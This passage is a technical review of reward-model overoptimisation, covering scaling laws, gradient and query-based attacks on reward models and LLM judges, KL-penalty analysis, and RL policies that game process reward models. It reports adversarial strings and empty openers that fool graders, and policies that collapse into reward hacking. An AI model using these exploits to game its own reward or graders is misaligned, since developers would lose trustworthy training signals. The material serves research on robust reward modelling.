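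To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded, for each reward model, the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached across different values of n. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

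The square root is harder to establish than the logarithm. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for that model, too close to √(log M) to tell the two apart, and fit slightly better when the preference labels contained noise. For the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better. The number of prompts grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, because each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the gains may have come from more varied prompts as much as from more comparisons.

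The theory also doesn't match the experiment exactly. It assumes that a comparison gives no information about any other reply, whereas developers train reward models to generalise to new replies, and all the test prompts were new. The good fit is evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but not that they do so for the reason given in the proof.

Gao and colleagues' 2022 curves show how far a policy can move before gold reward falls, for a given reward model. The 2026 law relates that distance to the amount of data used to train the reward model. Each additional nat of useful optimisation requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and moving the policy further without more data yields no further gain. The law describes the best achievable reward, which levels off where the 2022 curves turn down, so it does not predict the fall. How badly a policy does after the peak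 still depends on the particular reward model's errors.

The law is a loose rule for setting a KL budget. The proof shows that no policy can benefit from more than ln(1 + 2aM) nats, but the matching construction only guarantees gains up to about ln(a√(2M)) nats, roughly half as many. For 300,000 comparisons and a = 1, these limits are 13.3 and 6.7 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with n of about 1.6 million and 2,100.

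Applying the budget to RL is even riskier, because Aouad and colleagues did not train any policy. As a stand-in for RL, they reweighted the 8,192 replies they had already drawn by exponentiated score, which approximates π* directly. A real RL run also accumulates KL from changes that don't affect the score, so a budget of log M nats could stop it well before it has learned what it could from the preference data.

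## Gradient-found token strings and what they cost under a KL penalty

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning find high-scoring text by sampling from a policy, but an attacker with the reward model's weights can search for it directly. A gradient attack can fool an image classifier in a few dozen steps, but text is harder to attack this way because a token can't change by a small amount.

### From a gradient to a token

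A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several thousand numbers. The score has a gradient with respect to those numbers, just as an image's score has one with respect to its pixels. But only the embeddings of real tokens correspond to text. If an attacker moves an embedding slightly in the direction that raises the score, the result matches no token, and rounding it to the nearest token usually gives back the original.

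The attacker therefore has to jump to a different token, and the gradient can wrongly predict the effect of such a large change. Suppose an embedding is a single number x, the score is x − x²/2, the current token is at 0 and the only alternative is at 3. The slope at 0 is 1, which predicts a gain of 3 from the swap, but the score falls by 1.5. If x were a pixel value, the attacker could set it to 1 and gain 0.5, but no token has that embedding.

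Token-gradient search gets around this by using the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known version, dates from 2023, when researchers built it to get chatbots past their safeguards. Applied to a reward model, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current string to get the gradient gᵢ at each position i.
2. Estimate the effect of every possible swap. Replacing token a with token v at position i changes the score by about (Eᵥ − Eₐ) · gᵢ, where Eᵥ is the embedding of v.
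3. Draw a few hundred swaps at random from those with the best estimates.
4. Score each resulting string with an ordinary forward pass and continue from the best one.

For a string of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, one backward pass can rank all 2.56 million single-token swaps. Testing them all would take 2.56 million forward passes, whereas a standard GCG step tests 512. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) puts a standard run of 500 steps at 256,000 queries. Most of the work is therefore queries that an attacker without the weights could also make, and the gradient is used to choose which strings to try.

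*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that skips the backward pass and predicts the gradient from the model's forward pass. The prediction can be rough because it is only used to shortlist swaps, and the search still chooses the final swap by its true score.

### What the search finds on a reward model

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, adapted GCG to look for the replies that a reward model scores highest. Single-token replies didn't require a search, so the team had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

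On a model with 2 billion parameters, the best single token was "LOVE", which scored about 4.6. Starting from a few x's, GCG found "LIFE." preceded by two asterisks, which scored 9.4 on the same model. When the question no longer asked for one word, a search from a longer row of x's found a string that began "Ultimate answer & undervalued", continued with praise for authentic love, and scored 9.7. A search from a sentence saying that no single thing is best found a garbled string about subjectivity that scored 9.3. The starting text influenced which string the search found, but the scores were similar.

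It isn't clear whether these strings fool the reward model, because the question has no right answer and no one graded the replies independently. Many of the strings are ungrammatical, and Christian and colleagues suspect that this distinguishes them from anything a finished chatbot would write. The researchers leave open how a reward model's odd preferences interact with a KL penalty.

### Searching for words without a gradient

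Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, attacked judges using only the scores the judges returned. A judge here is a general language model prompted to grade a text, in this case from 1 to 5. They wanted a single phrase that would raise the grade of any summary when added to the end. They tried every word in an English word list, kept the one that raised the average grade most across 40 summaries, and then chose the next word the same way. With a list of 100,000 words, choosing each word would take 4 million gradings.

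The search on FlanT5-xl, a judge with 3 billion parameters, produced the phrase "outstandingly superexcellently outstandingly summable". They then added it to summaries of other articles. Each article had 16 summaries, so the average rank without the phrase was 8.5. They also tried the phrase on three judges that the search had never queried:

| Judge | Average grade without the phrase | Average grade with it | Average rank with it |
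|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl | 3.73 | 4.74 | 1.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 9.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 1.83 | 10.46 |

Adding four meaningless words to almost any summary made the judge under attack rank it first, but the same words lowered the grade from two of the other judges. Phrases used to attack judges of dialogue transferred better. Judges that compare two texts were much harder to fool. When FlanT5-xl compared summaries, a four-word phrase raised a summary's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.3%.

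Adding gradients didn't help. When Raina and colleagues started GCG from their best phrases, the average rank worsened from 1.03 to 2.42 for summaries and from 1.07 to 3.56 for dialogue. This is weak evidence against gradients in general, because GCG ran with its default settings, and a version that kept the starting phrase unless a swap improved it could not have done worse on the texts it searched over. But the result fits how GCG uses the gradient, which is to save queries by narrowing the choice of swaps. A search that can try every word has less need for this.

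They also tested a detector that flags texts with high perplexity, meaning texts to which another language model assigns low probability. Its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were mostly between 0.70 and 0.82. Half of the test texts contained a phrase, so flagging every text would already have scored 0.67. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so four strange words have little effect on it in a long summary.

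More recent attacks let a language model write the changes, which takes far fewer queries. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) allowed its attack, BITE, 25 interactions with the judge per answer. BITE chooses among eight style edits, such as making an answer longer, and a helper model makes the edit. BITE learns from the judge's grades which edits work on which answers. It raised grades by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale, depending on the judge, and more than 65% of attacks raised the grade. The edited answers transferred poorly between judges.

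Some of that gain may be deserved, since clearer writing can make an answer better. BITE also keeps the highest of many grades, so random variation in grading raises its score. In a test on AI-written research papers, the DeepSeek-R1 judge gave an average score of 5.67 before any edits, 6.84 after repeated rewriting for clarity, 7.31 after edits chosen at random and 7.63 after BITE. Rewriting for clarity alone achieved more than half of BITE's improvement.

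*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a search that comes closer to producing true fooling inputs. The search rewrote flawed answers to raise their scores on PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud grading service, while keeping the original errors. Adding long irrelevant suffixes to these rewrites made the service's grades unreliable.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give fuller query counts in *JevAdvBench*. They attacked Jev, a language model that answers with a probability or a choice instead of text, and allowed 64 to 1,024 queries per question, depending on the type of edit. Excluding edits that changed the right answer, the attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. Repeating the same request unedited did so 0.17% of the time. In a smaller sample, feeding Jev's answers back into the search raised the success rate from 13.1% to 43.2%.

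The type of edit mattered more than the number of queries. Replacing words with synonyms changed at most 9.1% of decisions with up to 256 queries, while inserting a plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer changed 77.2% with up to 96.

### Testing Starling 7B

High-scoring strings matter for training only if a policy could learn to produce them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty prevents this. That depends on how quickly very high scores become rarer as they increase, so they examined the scores of Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, in three ways.

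They first scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens. Most scores fell in a single hump, with somewhat more extreme values than a normal distribution would have, and statistical tests of the extremes gave ambiguous results. They then scored 16,000 strings of up to 133 tokens generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, each starting from five random tokens. These scores were close to normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The second sample is more relevant to training because a real reference policy produces text like Llama's and almost never produces random tokens.

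Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also ran accelerated coordinate gradient (ACG), a faster relative of GCG, for 1,000 iterations on a string of 133 tokens. The best string scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability under Llama of −1,339.70 nats, or about −10.1 per token. Picking tokens uniformly at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4 per token, so the string was only slightly more likely per token under Llama than under random choice.

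Suppose a policy writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. With α = 0.01 and L₀ = 1,339.70, its KL divergence from Llama is approximately:

KL ≈ α · (ln α + L₀) = 0.01 · (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

The paper's result of 13.35 is right, although it prints a minus sign before 1,339.70 that would make the divergence negative. The gain in average score is α times the difference between the string's score and Llama's usual score. The paper writes this as 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.02571, but that product is 0.0190. The printed answer fits a usual score of −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.5706. Either way, the policy gains less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

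For the same KL divergence, best-of-n would raise the reward model's score much more than mixing in the ACG string. Setting ln n − (n − 1)/n equal to 13.35 gives n of about 1.7 million. If Llama's scores were normally distributed, the best of that many replies would on average score about five standard deviations above the mean. The real figure is probably lower, because the distribution's longer tail is on the low side.

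### The price of an improbable string

The KL-penalised optimum from the previous section, in which each reply's probability is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns this example into a general rule. Compare a strange string x with a typical reply y, and let L be the number of nats by which x is less likely under the reference policy:

L = ln π₀(y) − ln π₀(x)

Dividing the optimum's probability for x by its probability for y gives:

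π*(x) / π*(y) = exp( [r(x) − r(y)] / β − L )

The ratio is greater than 1 only when r(x) − r(y) > βL, so under the KL penalty a string can't dominate the optimum unless it gains more than β points of score per nat of improbability.

Offsetting this penalty is necessary but not sufficient for the string to make up more than half of all replies. The string must also meet the higher threshold from the previous section, about β · ln(1/π₀(x)). This threshold is a minimum because the optimum gives more weight to the best-scoring ordinary replies, which score above the average.

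For the ACG string, ln(1/π₀(x)) is about 1,340. With β = 0.1, the string would need to score 134 points more than ordinary replies to offset the penalty, but it scores only 2.57 more. The penalty excludes it unless β is below about 0.0019. Sampling is an even stronger barrier, since Llama would generate the string about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts.

Short phrases incur a much smaller penalty. Suppose a reference policy gives each of Raina and colleagues' four odd words a probability of one in a million. The phrase then adds about 55 nats. With β = 0.1 the penalty is 5.5 points, more than the whole range of a five-point scale. With β = 0.01 it is 0.55 points, less than the gain of about 1.0 that the phrase produced on the judge it was made for. The optimum would then favour a summary with the phrase over the same summary without it, although a policy would need some 10²⁴ attempts to write the phrase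 by chance. The fluent rewrites in the 2026 attacks should incur an even smaller penalty, because a language model wrote them.

ACG optimised only the score, so it did not favour likely tokens. A search for strings that still score well after a KL penalty would instead maximise r(x) + β · ln π₀(x), and might find a string with a slightly lower score but a much smaller penalty. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible strings and that a stronger optimiser might find higher scores.

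The tests also leave a wide gap between what sampling can detect and the ACG string. A sample of 16,000 replies gives little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000, or about 10 nats, while the ACG string lies at 1,340 nats. If no string could gain more than 2.57 points, then with β = 0.1 an exploit missed by the sample could outweigh its KL penalty only if it lay between about 10 and 26 nats. Larger gains would widen this range, and later attacks have found much larger ones on reward models from 2025.

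### When scores have heavy tails

A penalty per nat of KL divergence protects the policy only if very high scores are improbable enough. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability F̄(t) of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, meaning that e^{at} · F̄(t) grows without limit for every a > 0.

By their first theorem, if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. Another theorem extends this to language models, because a reply's score depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

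The proof raises the probability of scores above t to c/t and shrinks the probability of everything else in proportion. These replies score more than t, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost is at most about:

KL ≈ (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F̄(t) )

With a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls towards zero as t rises. The table below applies this with c = 10 to a power law, F̄(t) = 1/t³, and to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

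| Distribution of scores | t | Share of replies above t | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |
| Normal | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5,000 nats |
| Normal | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 5,000,000 nats |

Under the power law, rarer and more extreme exploits require less KL divergence for the same gain, while under the normal distribution they require far more. In the normal case, the smallest divergence that gains 10 points is 50 nats, which comes from shifting the whole distribution. The penalty βL differs in the same way. Under the power law, the penalty for scores above t is about 3β · ln t, and for any β the gain t eventually exceeds it. Under the normal distribution, the penalty is about βt²/2, which exceeds t once t is greater than 2/β.

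Suppose that true quality has a light tail but the reward model's errors have a heavy one. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high average score even as its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches zero, but in that limit its average quality can rise no higher than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

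The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing, in which case quality might grow too. A real reward model also reads a limited number of tokens, so its scores are bounded and can't be strictly heavy-tailed. The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether the scores follow a heavy-tailed pattern up to large values. Capping the reward removes the problem but can create another where the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system would then have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

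They also produced the failure deliberately by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, with PPO. The reward was a reward model's score plus a planted error that grew steeply with the number of times "the" appeared. The KL penalty was adjusted automatically during training to target a fixed divergence. Midway through, the policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its replies were crammed with the word, and the reward passed 10⁹. This exploit was unusually easy to find because each additional "the" raised the reward, so the policy could reach it step by step. The final policy also differs from those in the theorem, which exploit errors so rarely that they stay close to the reference.

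### When light tails are reassuring

A companion theorem covers the hopeful case, in which the reward is true quality plus an error, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. As β approaches zero, the average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit. According to the paper's discussion, the theorem also requires the size of the error to be independent of the reply's quality, but the theorem as printed omits this assumption.

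In a simulation of best-of-n with independent errors, the effect of increasing n depended on the tail of the error distribution, as expected. Quality rose steadily with n when the errors were normal. When they followed a heavy-tailed lognormal or Student's t distribution, quality rose and then fell, with the peak at n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases. With the still heavier-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never rose much above its starting point.

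Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that it can't be replaced by a requirement that errors average zero at every level of quality. In their counterexample, quality is normal with standard deviation 1. Replies with quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other replies have no error. Almost all replies with a reward above a high threshold come from the middle group, because a large error is far more likely than exceptional quality. Average quality can therefore never rise much above 1, however high the threshold. Its limit is 1, not 0 as the paper states, because within the middle group the better replies need a smaller error to pass. Either limit supports the paper's point, since under independence quality would have grown without limit.

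Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate the independence assumption. Starling's scores look light-tailed, which suggests that its errors are too, and if those errors were independent, the theorem would rule out overoptimisation. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that replies with large errors also tend to be worse, perhaps because they have features that raise the reward model's score but that people don't like. They also say that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in open models.

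## Gradient search and reinforcement learning on the same process reward models

The gradient attacks and RL runs described so far mostly targeted different reward models, so differences between their results could come from the scorers as much as from the optimisers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning. The score rᵢ of step i depends only on the question and the steps up to i, because the model reads from left to right.

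To use such a model as a reward, developers have to turn the step scores into one number R for the whole solution. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, available with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used its score for the last step, rₙ. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is meant to find the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score, min(r₁, …, rₙ).

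The Skywork models were built from Qwen2.5-Math too, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained comes from the wider Qwen2.5 family, so their results may not carry over to scorers built from other model families.

### What the scorers notice

Before optimising anything, Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions or their questions, and recorded the average change in score:

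| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pairing the solution with another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The paper concludes that these models detect fluent text instead of checking reasoning. Its averages don't support that for Qwen, because Qwen's scores respond to changed numbers, which a pure fluency detector wouldn't notice. Qwen is weak on relevance, since it gives a solution almost the same score when the question is removed. The paper's text also says that Skywork penalises mismatched questions and Qwen largely misses them, but its averages show the larger drop for Qwen.

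### From continuous vectors to real tokens

The gradient search looked for one string that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions at once. The solutions were to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American maths contest.

In a first test, the search could add any embedding vector, including ones that match no token. Adding a single vector to the end of each solution raised Skywork-1.5B's average score substantially. Such a vector can't be entered as text, so the next version of the search had to end with real tokens.

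It gives every token v in the vocabulary a probability pᵢᵥ at each position i. The scorer then reads a blend of token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, and the search can change the weights smoothly by following the gradient. (The method, Gumbel-Softmax, also adds random noise to the weights at each step, so that the search tries different blends.) To turn the blends into tokens, the search subtracts a penalty on their entropy:

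maximise average R − λ · Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(pᵢ) = −Σᵥ pᵢᵥ · ln pᵢᵥ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token has an equal share. The weight λ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 steps. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an even blend has an entropy of 11.9 nats per position, or 1,190 nats for 100 positions. The penalty for this blend rises from 0.12 at the start to 119 at the end, so the search can explore blends early on with little penalty. Since the score can't exceed 1, the best string at the end can have at most 10 nats of entropy in total, an average of 0.1 nats per position. That corresponds to about 98% of the probability on one token.

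The one-dimensional example from the previous section, with score x − x²/2 and tokens only at 0 and 3, shows why the penalty matters. A blend of two-thirds of the first token and one-third of the second is at x = 1 and scores 0.5, while the tokens themselves score 0 and −1.5. Without a penalty, the search would settle on this blend and lose the gain when it switched to a real token. When λ exceeds about 0.84, no blend beats the token at 0.

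The penalty also favours whichever token already has the most weight at each position, even if that token scored well only as part of a blend. GCG avoids this problem by scoring real strings at every step, but it takes more computation. If each of the 1,000 steps here used all eight solutions, the search took 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes, compared with 256,000 queries for a standard GCG run.

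### What gradient search achieved

Tiwari and colleagues then tried each string on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, which the search had not used:

| Scorer | Tokens added | Score on the search's solutions | Score on new solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0 | 0.237 | 0.305 |
| | 1 | 0.289 | 0.335 |
| | 50 | 0.576 | 0.529 |
| | 100 | 0.954 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0 | 0.287 | 0.320 |
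| | 1 | 0.222 | 0.261 |
| | 50 | 0.352 | 0.389 |
| | 100 | 0.346 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| | 1 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| | 50 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| | 100 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

In the attack on Skywork-1.5B, a string of 100 tokens roughly tripled the score of solutions it had not been tuned on, so it exploited a general weakness in the scorer. The successful strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

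The attack barely changed Skywork-7B's scores. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model's size helped. That is possible, but the 100-token string did slightly worse than the 50-token one even on the solutions used in the search. A longer string gives the attacker more freedom, so a thorough search should usually do at least as well with it. The paper lists a single random seed, and one run on eight solutions can't show whether the model is more robust or the search was unlucky.

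On Qwen-7B, the string meant to raise the score lowered it from 0.658 to 0.437. The paper says this scorer "resists optimization entirely". It attributes this to the scorer's use of the lowest step score, arguing that improving one step pushes others down, but doesn't test this explanation separately.

### Reinforcement learning against Skywork

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 problems with GRPO, an RL method that reinforces replies scoring above their group's average. The process reward model's score was the only reward. They ran this against Skywork-1.5B and Qwen-7B but not Skywork-7B, so only two scorers were tested with both gradient search and RL.

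Against Skywork-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 3–4%, or about one of the contest's 30 problems. The scorer, which is meant to estimate the chance of success, therefore overestimated it by a factor of 20 or more.

The policy could initially solve hardly any of these problems, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Lyu and colleagues likewise saw exploitation only on hard problems. The run shows that Skywork-1.5B will reward worthless work from a policy that can't do better, but a policy trained on problems it could sometimes solve might have improved before exploiting the reward model.

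The paper doesn't report a KL coefficient for either run, or the group size and learning rate for GRPO. Its appendix lists settings only for the token search. The results therefore can't show whether a KL penalty would have prevented the exploitation, or how many scores the policy needed to find it.

To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. If the gain had come from the content, the score should have stayed about the same. These were the averages from Skywork-1.5B:

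| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that. Tiwari and colleagues therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style.

The other 57% of the gain survived a change of wording, but it could come from anything that rewording preserves, such as the number of steps or the kind of claims made. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so most of this 57% probably also reflects the scorer's mistakes rather than better reasoning.

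The 43% figure holds only if rewording has no effect of its own on the score. Rewording lowered the score of ordinary solutions by only 0.02, but that was measured on Skywork-7B, not the 1.5-billion-parameter model in this test. The paper reports no score for reworded solutions from the original policy, which would have been the natural control. If rewording alone lowered the score by 0.05, the share due to style would fall to 30%. GPT-4o might also repair or drop parts of a muddled argument while rewording it, and the resulting change in score would also be attributed to style.

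### One empty sentence against Qwen

The policy trained against Qwen-7B reached a score of 1.0 within 100 steps, while its accuracy fell to zero. It answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Scoring a solution by its lowest step score favors shorter solutions. Suppose that each step has an independent 10% chance of a low score. A ten-step solution then has a 35% chance of avoiding one, and a one-step solution has a 90% chance. A single step with no mathematics in it does even better. The policy can arrive at such a solution gradually, since each step it leaves out removes one chance of a low score.

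GRPO also gives the policy no way back, because it learns nothing from a group of identical scores.

Whether the sentence fooled the learned part of the scorer is debatable, because the model is meant to find mistakes and the sentence contains none. The fault lies at least partly in rewarding a solution whenever the model finds no mistakes, and a simple rule that gives zero to any reply without a final answer would have blocked this exploit. The learned model is more clearly at fault in the case of Skywork-1.5B, because its score is supposed to be the chance of success.

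The sentence would also incur a far smaller KL penalty than a string of 100 unlikely tokens. Suppose the reference policy writes it and then stops once in a million replies, a negative log-probability of 13.8 nats. A gain of 0.7 points would then exceed the penalty whenever β is below about 0.05. The string that fooled Skywork-1.5B gained a similar amount, but if each of its tokens added 10 nats, as in the string found against Starling, β would have to be below about 0.0007.

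### Does Qwen resist optimisation?

A policy that reaches a perfect score in 100 steps rules out the broad form of the claim. But the RL run doesn't prove that the gradient search missed anything, because the two optimisers could change different parts of the text. The search could only insert tokens between the question and a flawed solution, so the flawed steps stayed in place, whereas the policy wrote the whole answer and could leave them out.

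The restriction was severe for a scorer that reports its lowest step score. Text added after a mistake can't help, because the mistake already has its score and a further step can't raise the minimum. Tiwari and colleagues therefore put the tokens before the solution, where the string had to make the scorer rate every wrong step in eight different solutions as right. If the search had been free to replace the solutions, it could have found the policy's sentence, which is only about a dozen tokens long.

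A search that maximises a score and ends up lowering it may also be weak. As with image classifiers, a failed gradient attack doesn't show that the scorer is robust until a different optimiser has failed under the same rules. The search has two likely weaknesses. The gradient of a minimum comes only from the lowest-scoring step, so it doesn't show when a change harms another step. The scores may also be too close to 0 or 1, where gradients can shrink almost to nothing, as they did on overconfident image classifiers. If the scorer uses the usual logistic function, a wrong step with a score of 0.001 has a gradient about a thousandth as large as that of the raw score behind it. The entropy penalty could then influence the choice of tokens more than the score does. Optimising the raw score and replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation would test both possibilities.

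However, the fall from 0.658 to 0.437 does not prove that the search was weak, because the attacker had to insert something, and any text placed between a question and its solution may lower the score. The right comparison is with random tokens of the same length. The paper makes a comparison of this kind by perturbing each string slightly and computing the volume under the resulting surface of scores. On Qwen, as the strings grew from one token to 100, this volume fell from 1.42 to 0.42 for random strings and rose from 1.42 to 1.57 for optimised ones. So arbitrary insertions seem to lower scores more as they get longer, and the search offset much of that effect. In that sense Qwen did respond to optimisation, though not enough for flawed solutions to score higher than they had without an insertion.

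The two volumes are equal for a single token, which suggests the search did no better than chance with one token. Trying every token in a vocabulary of 150,000 on all eight solutions would take 1.2 million forward passes and show whether a better token exists.

The averages are also sensitive to individual solutions because each covers only eight. Qwen's average on the new solutions fell by 0.042 with 100 tokens, but changing one solution's score from 0 to 1 would move the average by 0.125. Before any attack, the same scorer gave the flawed solutions an average of 0.658 for one year's contest and 0.287 for the next.

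Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, raised scores from the same Qwen model without any search. They added steps that restated or rechecked earlier ones, which left the final answer unchanged. The score rose by more than 10% for 47.6% of the 4,687 solutions they tested. Their analysis assumes that a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If k steps average r̄, adding m steps that average r̄ₘ changes the score by:

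m · (r̄ₘ − r̄) / (k + m)

If step scores are averaged, adding four restatements that score 0.9 to a four-step solution that averages 0.5 raises its score to 0.7. The minimum would stay the same unless the new steps changed how the model scored the old ones. So the Qwen scorer can be vulnerable to padding under one rule for combining step scores and to empty answers under another. Not every rise produced a fooling input, because the 10% threshold is relative, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.056 counts, and because some of the solutions were correct.

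### How the training rule changes the exploit

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Stop Summation* that policies end up giving empty answers when the reward is the lowest step score. They trained their own process reward model and used it to train policies on about 8,000 maths problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. In their main run, the policy's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3% at its best checkpoint. Around training step 270, the scorer's reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

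They attribute this to the scorer processing text from left to right, so its grade for "Thank you." can't depend on whether a solution follows. The same explanation applies to Tiwari and colleagues' empty sentence, which would have been a good first step if the policy had continued.

Training stayed useful for much longer in Cheng and colleagues' run before the exploit took over. The problems were easier and the policy was larger, with 7 billion parameters, so it could raise its score without exploiting the scorer. The scorers and training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered most.

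Cheng and colleagues got different exploits from the same scorer by changing how training assigned credit to steps. The usual rule credits each step with the sum of all later rewards. The scorer gave high scores to planning steps and low scores to incorrect solution steps, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything, and training collapsed by its 25th step. Another version compared each step with the average step in other replies. This penalised replies with many steps, so the policy put everything into one very long step. The policy had the same access to the scorer in all these runs, and the update rule determined which weakness it found first.

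Adding a little reliable feedback helped. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for 10% of the problems and rewarded the policy for matching them, training remained stable and the benchmark average reached 53.3%. A similar run on a different model, with the process rewards doubled, collapsed at step 365. By then the policy was writing long, repetitive replies that the answer checker still accepted as correct.

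A process reward can also encourage too many steps. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes agents that edit videos. When the process reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished video fell. The agents ran out of their interaction budget in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% when only the finished video was rewarded. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely solved the problem. On one of the four task types, the agents then improved by 0.141, compared with 0.050 without any process reward.

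### The same openers fool language-model judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, also discovered through a failed RL run that empty openers can fool a scorer. Their scorer was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that received the question, the policy's reply and the correct answer, and checked whether the reply matched the answer. During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy was writing phrases such as "Solution" and "Thought process:", and the scorer was marking them correct.

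This is a clearer case of a fooling input than the one on Qwen's process reward model. The judge had the right answer in front of it and the reply contained no answer at all. Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies on many judges. These are the shares of questions on which each judge accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as a correct answer:

| Judge | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH (competition problems) | AIME, 1983–2024 |
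|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.8% | 86.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.2% | 27.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 53.6% | 42.6% | 15.3% |
| o1 | 37.3% | 15.2% | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.4% | 44.5% | 47.7% |

The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted a single colon as a correct answer to 90.8% of the GSM8K questions. These models are more than a year old, so the rates are weak evidence about the judges that laboratories use today. But the larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one, so a more capable judge isn't automatically harder to fool.

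Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger model's average error rate across the ten replies from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem and comparing its own answer with the reference. The change helped much less on open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to make sense of the reply.

An optimiser's starting point determines whether it finds these openers. Lyu and colleagues' policy rarely wrote them, and without extra help it never learned to exploit them. The judge in that work answered only yes or no, so a reply that was merely closer to an empty opener got no extra reward. Qwen's process reward model returns a graded score, which can reward a policy for each risky step it leaves out. This may explain why the exploit appeared so much sooner with that model.

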